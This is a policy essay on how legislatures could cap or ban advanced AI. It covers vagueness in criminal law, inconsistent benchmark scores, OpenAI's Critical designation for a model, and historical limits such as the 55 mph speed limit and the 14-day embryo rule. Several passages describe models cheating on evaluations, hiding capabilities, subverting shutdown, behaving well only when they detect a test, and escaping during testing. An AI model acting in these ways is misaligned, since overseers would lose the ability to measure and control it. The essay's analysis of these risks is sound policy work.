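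The leading recent case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to having a gun after a felony conviction, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. A federal statute raised the minimum to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause of the statute counted any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and the government argued that this included possessing a short-barreled shotgun. The Supreme Court struck down the clause. To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime, estimate the risk of injury, and then decide whether that risk was "serious". The Court had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases without finding a consistent way to do it.

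The Sanders-Casar bill's 20-year maximum sentence for recklessness would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside the chartered companies, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An executive on trial would argue that the definition of superintelligence has the same two defects as the clause in *Johnson*, because nobody knows how to measure performance across human domains or what level of it is too high. The executive could add that a prosecutor might charge one company and ignore a rival with an equally capable model.

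The government would have a good reply, since the Court in *Johnson* objected to judging an imaginary crime, whereas a jury would judge an actual AI system. The Court wrote that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), it had also explained that a law is vague if nobody can tell what the forbidden fact is, not merely because that fact is hard to prove.

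That distinction helps one half of the definition much more than the other. The meaning of being able to overthrow the federal government is fairly clear, even though nobody could safely test a system for it. But two experts could agree on a complete set of test results for a model and still disagree about whether it exceeds human beings "across most domains". The September summary's description of disempowerment had a similar problem because it included "undermining" the government, which might cover a system that is merely good at political propaganda.

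The ban on precursor traits most resembles the clause in *Johnson*, because it combines the phrase "could lead to" with a list of six traits. If the list is complete, the phrase has little effect. If the six are only examples, a jury would have to imagine how some other trait might develop in a future system and decide whether that system would count as superintelligence.

Even the listed traits are open to interpretation. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Reason, people could debate whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly". Reason considers "automate" clearer, but a simple program that schedules experiments overnight also automates part of AI research. If the bill covers partial automation, its meaning is clear but it bans ordinary tools, and if it covers only systems that automate the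 whole process, it may not apply to any current model.

A court could narrow the ban on superintelligence instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a vague federal fraud law by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. Judges could similarly read the ban as covering only a system that beats leading experts in nearly every field. That reading would give developers clearer notice of what is banned, but it would allow systems that the sponsors surely want to forbid.

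### What a guilty mind and agency rules could repair

Supporters of the bill can point out that it punishes only recklessness, so nobody would go to prison for a result they honestly didn't expect. Courts give this some weight. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), decided eight days before *Johnson*, a man who sold "bath salts" was prosecuted under a law banning drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew he was dealing with a controlled substance, or knew the features that made it one, and said that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness.

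A recklessness requirement protects defendants less than a knowledge requirement, because recklessness is easier to prove. It also fixes only part of the defect. Suppose an executive has seen tests in which a model outperforms lawyers, doctors and programmers. She knows what the model can do, but she may still not know whether those fields amount to "most domains". The requirement would protect her much less than it would protect a colleague who never learned about the tests.

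The new department could do more by publishing rules that list the domains, choose the human comparison group, name a test for each domain and set a passing score. It could also answer companies' questions in advance, since the bill would make them submit plans before developing a system. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law requiring a license to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court noted that businesses can often ask officials what a rule means before acting.

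Congress would have to delegate this power to the department clearly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so without a clear delegation a developer could follow the department's rules and still lose if a judge read the ban more broadly. A court might excuse a company that had relied on official advice, but a careful lawyer would not want to depend on that. Delegation also means that Congress itself fixes less of the limit as the department's rules settle more questions.

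The safest course would be to punish people for disobeying an order about a named system. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Someone who received such an order could hardly claim not to know which system it covered. But officials could issue the order only after the system existed and they had found it.

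### One model, two scores

If a rule names a test, that test must produce much the same result whoever runs it. Two findings from 2026 show how difficult this is for advanced AI.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The system takes the test through a harness, which is software that passes it information and carries out its moves. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information the model keeps available as it works.

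If the law banned any system that scored above 90 percent, Astra would have been legal by one of its scores and illegal by another on the same day. The foundation treats the lower score, 62.7 percent, as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies. A legislature that feared what a model could do might reasonably prefer the higher score, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model would also look for the best software to run it with. But then the developer's guilt could depend on software that somebody else wrote after the model came out. Even a perfect score would cover only one kind of reasoning, and the foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

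METR's measure, the time horizon, is closer to practical work. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. If the legal limit were 40 hours, the model could be well within it or at nearly seven times the limit, depending on the counting method.

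METR did not consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Better tasks would help with measurement, but they would not settle how to treat cheating, which depends partly on the law's purpose. An employer would count an attempt that exploits a flaw in the scoring as a failure, because it does not show that the model can do the work. A regulator worried about losing control might be more alarmed by the cheating than by an honest success.

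If a statute fixed the harness, the time allowed and the treatment of cheating, two laboratories would probably get similar scores, but developers would also know exactly which test to make their models fail. S. 2938 would partly address this with a testing program that tries to break through a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and with blind evaluations where feasible. Warner's board would reassess its tests from time to time. Both provisions make the tests harder to game, but also make next year's test harder for developers to predict.

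### A ban on something that already exists

Even a perfect test could detect a capability only after a model had it. A company that trains a model and then finds a forbidden capability already has an illegal model. The company could delete it, but a thief might already have copied it, or the model might have escaped during the test.

Developers can reduce this problem by saving copies during training and testing each one. If a company tested ten evenly spaced copies during a run of 10^26 operations, each copy would have received 10^25 more operations than the last. That is as much as an entire training run at the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause, so a good deal could change between two tests. Tests during training would also miss abilities that appear later. Astra's two scores differed by 37 points without any further training.

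The bill's main answer is to ban systems with precursor traits, such as the ability to speed up AI research or evade human control. This would set the limit some way before superintelligence, which is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about when the dangerous ability will appear. But the earlier the limit is set, the more existing systems it covers, and the bill's sponsors say current models already have some of the traits.

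A criminal ban could also discourage testing, because a company's lawyers may not want anyone to run a test that might prove its model is illegal. A recklessness standard would cover a developer that ignored obvious warnings, but prosecutors would find recklessness harder to prove without the test results. Congress could deal with this by protecting a developer that tested promptly, reported what it found and secured the model while officials decided what to do.

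Warner's bill allows a model to be built and is meant to have it examined before the public can use it. The 21-day period runs before a developer introduces the model into commerce, so the bill might do nothing about a breach during earlier internal testing, like the one at OpenAI in July. As written, the bill also does not require the agency to finish its tests before the model is released.

### When Astra crossed OpenAI's own line

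OpenAI had set its own capability limits before Congress considered any. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, had a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it specified adequate safeguards.

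On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organizations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

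This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of capability limits. Before the public could use Astra, OpenAI judged that the model had crossed a fairly specific line. OpenAI had complete access to the model and its own experts, and a government would need the same access and expertise. But the designation was the company's own judgment, which it did not have to prove to a jury or defend against a rival's tests.

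The episode is much less encouraging for anyone who wants a capability limit to stop a system from being built. Crossing the line led to tighter security and a restricted release. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether Astra had broken it and chose the consequences.

The Sanders-Casar bill would have treated Astra very differently, if the bill's trait about breaking into computers covers what OpenAI found. OpenAI would have had to remove the ability from the model or destroy the model, because the bill also forbids possession and internal use. A filter that refuses hacking requests would not be enough. Either step would protect the public better than a filter if someone tried to steal the model, since a thief could remove the filter. Either step would also take a useful tool away from people who repair software.

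### Bans on named abilities

A narrower law could drop the comparison with human intelligence and forbid a short list of dangerous abilities. Each ability would need only its own test, and a jury would not have to decide how many domains make up human thought. Casar has suggested a bill limited to recursive self-improvement.

Helping to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is probably the capability best suited to a legal limit. Few people have a lawful use for that help, and experts can say which steps are hardest. But the Sanders-Casar bill, as Roll Call describes it, refers to a capacity to "uplift" weapons design, and uplift has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose 20 percent of novices complete a laboratory step with a search engine and 30 percent complete it with an AI model. The model has raised their success rate by half, yet most of them still fail. Congress would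 have to decide whether that is enough uplift to reach the limit, and whether to test novices or trained scientists.

Biology also shows why the description of a banned capability must be narrow. The sponsors warn in a release in the Orlando Advocate that AI models can create never-before-seen viruses. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors might someday use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics. A ban on designing viruses would stop that work, but a ban limited to helping make human pathogens more dangerous could allow it.

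Deception alone is too broad for a legal limit, because any chatbot can tell a user something false. The definition of "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 is a better starting point because it covers only a system's deception of its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Testers can create situations that give a model a reason to deceive them in these ways and measure how often it does. A model might behave well only because it detected the test, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

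Hacking is the hardest ability to ban, because defenders need the same skill as attackers, and a model that gets better at writing software will usually get better at attacking it. Lawmakers who want to keep the defensive uses would have to restrict who can use the ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, instead of banning it.

Lawmakers could address recursive self-improvement by banning a practice instead of an ability. Reason reports that the Sanders-Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A "skinny bill" could forbid a company to start training a new model designed by an AI system unless a named person had reviewed and approved the design. The company would know before training whether it was complying, an inspector could ask to see the approval, and nobody would have to measure how much AI had accelerated research. But an engineer could approve hundreds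 of designs without understanding them, so Congress would have to specify what a review must involve.

A list of named abilities will also miss dangers that nobody thought to include. Warner's broader category of tasks that pose serious risks is too vague to base a prison sentence on, but officials could use it to choose which models to examine for dangerous abilities not on the list. If they found one, they would still need the power to act on it before Congress could add it.

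## How fixed numerical limits have fared in other fields

Governments wrote fixed numerical limits into law long before anyone proposed one for AI. Some have lasted for decades, while others changed within months. The table compares five well-known examples: the American speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the Delaney Clause on food additives that cause cancer, the British 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research, the ceiling on US federal debt, and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

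| | Speed limit | Delaney Clause | 14-day rule | Debt limit | Test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Speed on US highways | Additives that cause cancer in people or animals | Time an embryo may grow in a UK laboratory | Total federal borrowing | Size of underground nuclear tests |
| Why that number | A compromise to save fuel | Nobody knew a safe dose | Close to a biological change, and easy to count | Whatever Congress could agree on | A deal between two leaders |
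| Who could measure it | Any police officer with radar | Laboratories that test animals | The researchers, and inspectors who read their records | The Treasury | The country doing the test; others only roughly |
| Who bore the cost | Drivers and truckers | Makers of foods, dyes and pesticides | Researchers, and patients they might help | Anyone the government might fail to pay | Weapons designers |
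| Who could change it | Congress | Congress | Parliament | Congress | Both governments together |
| How long it held | 13 years in full, almost 22 in all | Since 1958, but 38 years for pesticides | Since 1990 | Often less than a year at a time | Since 1976 in practice, 1990 in law |
| How it ended | Congress repealed it in 1995 | Still law for additives and colorings | Still law | Still law, at $41.1 trillion | Still in force, but both countries had stopped testing by 1992 |

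### The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit

In the 1960s, most states let people drive at 70 or 75 miles an hour on main highways. After Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in October 1973, President Nixon proposed a national limit of 50 for cars and 55 for trucks to save fuel. Congress chose 55 for all vehicles. It threatened to withhold highway money from any state that allowed higher speeds, and within three months every state had complied, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

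The 55 mph limit did little for its original purpose, which was to save gasoline. Officials had hoped to cut gasoline use by 2.2 percent, but the encyclopedia article *National Maximum Speed Law* puts the saving at 0.5 to 1 percent. The limit outlived the oil crisis because it seemed to save lives. Road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, although Americans also drove fewer miles that year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *The Effectiveness of the 55 MPH National Maximum Speed Limit* (1980) describes a wide range of views, with some researchers crediting the limit for the entire drop. A National Research Council committee later estimated that slower driving had saved 3,000 to 5,000 lives in 1974, or between a third and a little over half of the drop in deaths.

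Millions of people ignored the 55 mph limit. According to *The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit*, a Heritage Foundation paper that argued for repeal, the federal government counted a state as failing to comply only if more than half of its drivers exceeded 55 for two years in a row. A state where 49 percent of drivers broke the law therefore didn't risk losing federal money. Montana fined daytime speeders just $5, for wasting fuel.

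In 1987, Congress let states raise the national 55 mph speed limit to 65 on rural interstates, and 38 did so by the end of the year. Baum, Wells and Lund (1989), in *Motor vehicle crash fatalities in the second year*, estimated that deaths on the affected roads in 1988 were 26 to 29 percent higher than if the limit had stayed at 55. Congress repealed the national limit anyway in November 1995. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it also stopped requiring states to report how many drivers obeyed their limits.

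The effect of repealing the 55 mph limit is the difference between the death rate after repeal and what it would have been without repeal. Supporters of repeal thought the fall in the death rate proved them right. The Cato Institute's *Speed Doesn't Kill* points out that 33 states raised their limits immediately and that the rate still fell to a record low in 1997. But the rate had been falling for decades as cars and medical care improved. If it would have fallen by 4 percent without repeal, and faster driving added 3 percent (invented figures), it would still have reached a record low, even though repeal had caused more deaths.

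Researchers who tried to make that comparison mostly found that higher limits led to more deaths. Lee Friedman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago attributed about 12,500 deaths over ten years to the repeal, UPI (2009) reported, or roughly 3 percent of all road deaths in that period. A later IIHS study, which counted every increase in state limits, estimated 33,000 deaths over 20 years, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Speed limit increases cause 33,000 deaths*. Work Truck (2005) describes a study that found no significant increase in deaths. On balance, this evidence suggests that the limit was still saving lives when Congress dropped it.

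### The Delaney Clause

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, added a clause to the food-additive law of 1958 that set a limit of zero for carcinogens. It bars regulators from approving any amount of an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists could not say how much of a carcinogen was safe, so any limit above zero would have been a guess. Congress added a similar clause for colorings in 1960.

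The clause forbade more over time, although its wording stayed the same, because chemists learned to detect far smaller traces of substances in food and laboratories tested many more chemicals on animals. A compute cap would instead become less strict, even if legislators never changed it, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks from the clause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that Orange No. 17, a dye used in cosmetics, gave a user at most a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used it, the chance of one extra cancer would have been a little over 1 percent. The FDA approved the dye, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the clause for colorings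 has no exception for trivial risks.

*Les v. Reilly* (1992) extended this reasoning to pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed traces of four pesticides in processed foods because it considered the cancer risk negligible. Kathleen Les and others challenged the decision. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them because Congress had written an absolute rule that the EPA could not relax, however small the risk.

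The decision made an existing inconsistency in the law much more serious. The clause treated a pesticide as an additive if processing concentrated it, but a looser standard applied to raw food. A farmer could therefore lawfully sell tomatoes with a residue that a company could not allow to build up in tomato paste. After *Les*, farmers and food companies had reason to bargain because they stood to lose many more pesticides, and so did environmental groups, which wanted better protection for children. In 1996, with no votes against the change in the House, Congress took pesticides out of the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm in raw and processed food alike.

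The clause still applies to colorings. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in candy and some medicines, because the dye causes cancer in male rats. FDA (2025) said it was acting "as a matter of law". According to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to Be Revoked* (2025), high doses of the dye raise a thyroid hormone in the rats, and the agency concluded that people do not get cancer this way. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers have another year.

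The FDA barred Red Dye No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats, but did not ban it from food, for the same reason, until 2025. It acted only after campaigners petitioned it in 2022. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3* (2025) notes that at least one more petition, against other colorings, is pending. The absolute rule gave officials no lawful way to exempt a harmless dye, but they could still delay enforcing it for decades. Under a cap on AI training, a developer whose large model turned out to be safe might similarly have to depend on officials not enforcing the cap until Congress changed the law.

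### The 14-day rule

British law forbids researchers to grow a human embryo for more than 14 days after fertilization, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak, a faint line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, normally appears at about two weeks. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think it is not yet an individual human being.

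The 14-day limit on human embryo research came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. She admitted that the number was partly arbitrary, but she wanted a limit that anyone could check, because "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and most countries that allow embryo research have adopted a similar rule.

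The 14-day limit on growing human embryos stopped almost nobody for its first 26 years, because laboratories in 1990 could keep embryos alive for only a few days. In 2016, scientists came close to the limit for the first time, and Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that growing embryos for more than two weeks is now feasible. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. Researchers hope that studying the following weeks would help explain miscarriages and birth defects.

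Pressure to extend the limit grew soon after it began to constrain research. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which enforces the rule, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The government replied in July 2025 that it had "no current plans" to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

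The House of Lords debated fertility law in June 2026. Baroness Deech, a former HFEA chair, suggested letting ministers extend the 14-day limit on embryo research by statutory instrument, which needs less of Parliament's time than a new Act. The Bishop of Chelmsford accepted that research between 14 and 28 days might lead to treatments but still opposed it, because "individuation and identity are significant to moral status", as quoted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026). The HFEA's proposals for the debate, set out in its *House of Lords debate* (2026), covered patient safety and fines but not the extension. The Nuffield Council planned to publish a full review of the limit in autumn 2026.

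The Dutch Senate loosened embryo law in November 2026 but kept the 14-day limit on research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). It voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, which Dutch law had forbidden.

Researchers have also found a partial way around the rule by growing stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, which British law does not clearly cover. The Nuffield Council opposes treating these models as embryos, partly because Australia's law has been read that way and such work there has effectively halted. It would rather have Parliament regulate them separately. Embryo models are like small AI systems that match larger ones, since both may come to do what lawmakers feared while staying outside the legal definition.

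### The debt limit

Congress first limited federal borrowing in 1917, and in 1939 it set a single ceiling of $45 billion on most of the debt. The ceiling is now $41.1 trillion. By early 2025, Congress had changed it 103 times since the Second World War (Congressional Research Service, 2025), or about once every nine months.

The number keeps moving because it conflicts with other laws. The government has to borrow whatever it spends beyond what it collects:

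new borrowing = spending − revenue

Congress sets spending and taxes in laws separate from the debt ceiling. If those laws commit the government to spend $7 trillion and raise only $5 trillion (round figures), it has to borrow $2 trillion regardless of the ceiling. When borrowing reaches the ceiling, the Treasury can keep paying bills for a few months with accounting moves it calls "extraordinary measures". After that it would have to miss payments, which the U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* warns would be catastrophic. Congress has always acted in time to prevent this.

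Since 2013, Congress has suspended the federal debt limit eight times instead of choosing a new number, and after each suspension the limit returned at a level that covered what the government had borrowed in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). In January 2025, it came back at $36.1 trillion, exactly the debt at the time. A compute cap that worked this way would rise to the size of the largest training run each time a suspension ended.

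A limit that Congress always raises can still influence policy, because lawmakers can demand something in return for their votes. In 2011, Republicans demanded spending cuts in return for raising the debt ceiling, and the law that followed increased it in stages by $2.1 trillion. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, the law also let the president make part of the increase. Supporters of an AI cap might likewise use each request for a higher cap to demand better safety tests. But they could hardly rely on this bargaining to prevent a catastrophe, because it works only if the cap eventually goes up.

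### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was a political choice. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), an account by a member of the Soviet delegation, says the negotiators left it to the two countries' leaders. The delegate had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and thought a limit as high as a megaton would have been hard to defend to the rest of the world.

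The limit did not take effect until March 1976, and the United States tested several much larger weapons before then. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for another 14 years. Both governments promised to respect the limit in the meantime but could not agree on how to check compliance.

A country knows roughly how powerful its own test was. Foreign scientists had to estimate the force from the shaking that reached their instruments, using a formula of this kind:

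magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

Here yield is the force of the explosion in kilotons. The value of b is about 0.8, while a depends on the rock. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site is old and cold and carries vibrations well, while the rock beneath the American test site in Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of them. If a were 0.3 higher at the Soviet site (a round figure for illustration), applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 356 kilotons.

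This mistake had political consequences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviets of breaking the limit and argued that nobody could verify it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that analysts had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests and made false accusations of cheating because they had not properly allowed for the difference in geology. Van der Vink and Paine say that people who wanted nuclear testing to continue misrepresented the uncertainty and called it a fatal flaw.

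The Reagan administration preferred to measure tests at the site. American scientists could lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculate the force of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This method, called CORRTEX, needed the host country's cooperation. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The experiments led to ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, and the United States began a moratorium two years later.

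Even with good measurements, a designer can misjudge how powerful a bomb will be. The two governments had therefore agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Without that understanding, each side would have had to stay well below 150 kilotons or risk being accused over a small error.

### What the limits that lasted have in common

The 14-day rule and the test limit kept their original numbers, and the Delaney Clause has kept its limit of zero for additives. Neither the speed limit nor any version of the debt limit lasted. Four differences might explain why some limits lasted and others didn't, and an AI cap would share some of the features that helped.

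A numerical limit is easier to monitor when few parties must obey it, and a breach stands out more. The test limit applied to two countries and the 14-day rule to a handful of British laboratories, while the speed limit applied to more than 100 million drivers. An AI cap at 10^25 operations would be easier to monitor for now, since few companies train models that large. But more of them can afford such runs each year, and if officials lowered the cap to keep up with better algorithms, it would also reach universities and small firms.

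Having few parties is clearly not enough to keep a limit fixed. The US debt limit binds only the Treasury, yet it has changed more often than any of the other limits. Congress sets it and also passes the laws that require borrowing above it. An AI cap could come under similar pressure if the government depended on models the cap forbade, for example because its armed forces had planned around them.

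**Little demand to exceed the limit.** In 1990, no researcher could keep an embryo alive for 14 days, so the rule didn't restrict anyone's work. Weapons designers wanted larger tests, but missiles were becoming more accurate and so needed smaller warheads. By contrast, drivers wanted to exceed 55 mph every day, and the government needs to borrow almost every year.

The comparison is least favorable to a cap here, because companies have trained models above 10^25 operations since 2023 and have built their businesses on training larger ones. Like the speed limit, a cap would restrict people from its first day. The people it stopped would be rich and well organized.

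Lawmakers could reduce the opposition by setting the cap above anything companies can do today, as Parliament did with embryos, but companies would soon reach it. Even with Aguirre's cap of 10^27, Kumar and Manning's middle forecast has two models above the limit by the end of 2026. Embryo researchers had 26 years before their limit affected them. A cap that gave AI developers as long would be very easy to pass but would protect nobody, because it would have to be about 4.5 × 10^15 times the size of the largest run (4^26, if training compute grew fourfold each year).

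A limit that is easy to measure seems to help mainly by preventing disputes about who has crossed it. Warnock wanted a number that anyone could count, and a radar gun gives a driver's speed at once. But the debt ceiling has not held, even though the Treasury knows the federal debt to the dollar. The nuclear test limit lasted despite more than a decade of argument between the two sides about measurement.

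Training compute resembles nuclear yield in that the developer knows the figure and outsiders have to estimate it. The treaty suggests that governments can accept rough estimates for a while if they already want to respect the limit, and that opponents will use any uncertainty to claim that the rule is unenforceable. The eventual solution was to let rivals take measurements at the test site, and the equivalent for AI would be to let inspectors into data centers. But training runs are harder to detect from a distance, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground on other continents, while a training run looks much like any other heavy use of chips.

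A treaty on AI could also copy the allowance for small accidental breaches, such as when a developer slightly exceeds the cap because it had to repeat some work. Such an allowance would be harder to write into a criminal statute, because it would in effect raise the limit.

Moral agreement has helped some fixed limits last. People who disagree about embryo research have accepted the 14-day rule as a compromise. Some would ban the research altogether but prefer a firm line to none. For many others, the number is more than a convenience because the primitive streak appears at about that time. The Delaney Clause lasted partly because few politicians wanted to vote to allow carcinogens in food. The 55 mph speed limit in the US had little moral support, since hardly anyone thought it was wrong to drive at 60.

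The 14-day rule for embryo research combined a moral line with a simple measurement, because the primitive streak, whose appearance mattered morally, happens to form close to a day that anyone could count. Nothing comparable happens to a model at 10^25 training operations. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but there is no such agreement on a compute limit, even among people who want one. A ban on superintelligence is closer to the kind of moral line that has lasted, because people can object to building it however much compute it takes, but it lacks a measurement as simple as counting days.

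The legal form of a limit explains little about whether it lasts. Changing any of the four domestic limits required a vote of the national legislature, yet Parliament has never changed the 14-day rule and Congress has changed the debt ceiling more than a hundred times. Congress can act quickly when keeping a limit would cause immediate and obvious harm, and it took only four years to exempt pesticides after *Les v. Reilly*. That weakens supporters' argument that a statutory AI cap would be hard to change because Congress is slow. Congress would be least likely to change the cap while its harms were hidden, for instance in medicines that nobody had yet discovered. It would be much more likely to do so if a Chinese company released a better model and American customers could see what they were missing.

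### What five chosen cases cannot show

These five limits are a poor sample because they are famous. People write about the debt ceiling because Congress keeps fighting over it and about the 14-day rule because it has survived so long. Thousands of less famous limits, such as those on building height or lead in paint, might have fared differently. So might the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, or the thresholds in export controls on computers.

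Five cases are also too few to separate four explanations, because four features that can each be present or absent have 16 possible combinations. The 14-day rule had few regulated parties, little demand, a clear line and a moral compromise, so its survival cannot be attributed to any one of them. The cases exclude limits that legislatures considered and rejected. If Congress adopts only the limits that powerful groups can tolerate, those limits will seem more durable than a cap that such groups opposed.

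How long a limit lasts is also a poor measure of whether it was worth having. The speed limit failed politically but probably saved thousands of lives. The Delaney Clause has outlasted it by three decades, and was most recently used to ban a dye that the FDA does not think causes cancer in people. Someone who wants an AI cap only to give safety research more time would be satisfied with 13 years, but someone who expects superintelligence to remain dangerous indefinitely would need a cap that outlasts all five of these limits.

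The harms also differ. When Congress raised the speed limit, researchers could count the deaths over the following years, compare states that had chosen different limits, and recommend lowering it again. If a government raised an AI cap too far and the worst predictions were right, there would be no time to study the results and lower it. None of the five limits applied to a technology that changed as fast as AI training. Embryo research took 26 years to come close to its limit. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a compute cap of 10^25 operations would after 26 years allow training that would have needed about 2.5 × 10^37 operations when the cap was set.

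## How exemptions and emergency clauses weaken a cap

Almost any cap that could pass a legislature would let somebody exceed it. An exemption gives particular people, purposes or products standing permission to do so. An emergency clause loosens the limit when officials declare that certain circumstances exist. How much either one reduces the cap's protection depends on how the harm comes about.

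Suppose 20 factories each release 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and every ton is equally harmful. Banning the pollutant prevents 2,000 tons of emissions a year. If lawmakers exempt one factory, the ban still prevents 1,900 tons, so exempting 5 percent of emissions reduces the ban's benefit by 5 percent.

People who want an AI cap mostly fear a harm that depends on the most dangerous system anyone builds. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem with a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so high walls elsewhere do little good. Scher and colleagues think of superintelligence this way, and write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

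Suppose again that a dangerous system would take 10^30 operations to train with today's methods, that uncapped training runs grow fourfold each year, and that efficiency triples each year. The table shows how long a cap of 10^25 operations would hold off that system.

| Who may exceed the cap | Years until the dangerous system |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.5 |
| One developer whose largest run so far is 10^25 | 4.6 |
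| One developer whose largest run so far is 10^27 | 2.8 |
| Everybody | 2.8 |

If everyone obeys the cap, it produces a delay of 7.7 years. Exempting the leading developer eliminates the entire delay. Exempting a developer a hundred times smaller still eliminates about three-quarters of it, provided that developer can pay for training runs that keep growing.

Some harms from AI, such as fraud, electricity use and lost jobs, are more like pollution. They add up across many systems, so exempting one small developer would do little harm. For accidents, the effect of an exemption can depend on how likely each developer is to cause one. If each of 20 developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. A cap that removes the risk from all but one exempt developer leaves about a twentieth of that danger. If each has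 a 50 percent chance, a catastrophe is almost certain without a cap, and the same exemption still leaves a 50 percent chance of one.

The sea wall comparison therefore fits if powerful systems are very likely to escape control, or if one developer is far ahead of the rest. It exaggerates the harm from an exemption if the exempt developer takes much better precautions than the others would have, or slows down because no rival is trying to catch up.

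### Methyl bromide and the ozone treaty

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also destroys ozone, so the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005. They allowed an exemption for "critical" uses. A country had to show that its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. A technical committee reviewed each request, and the members then set the exempt amount for a particular year.

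The United States used the exemption heavily. Its baseline, the 1991 level, was 25,528 metric tons.

| Year | US critical uses authorized (metric tons) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
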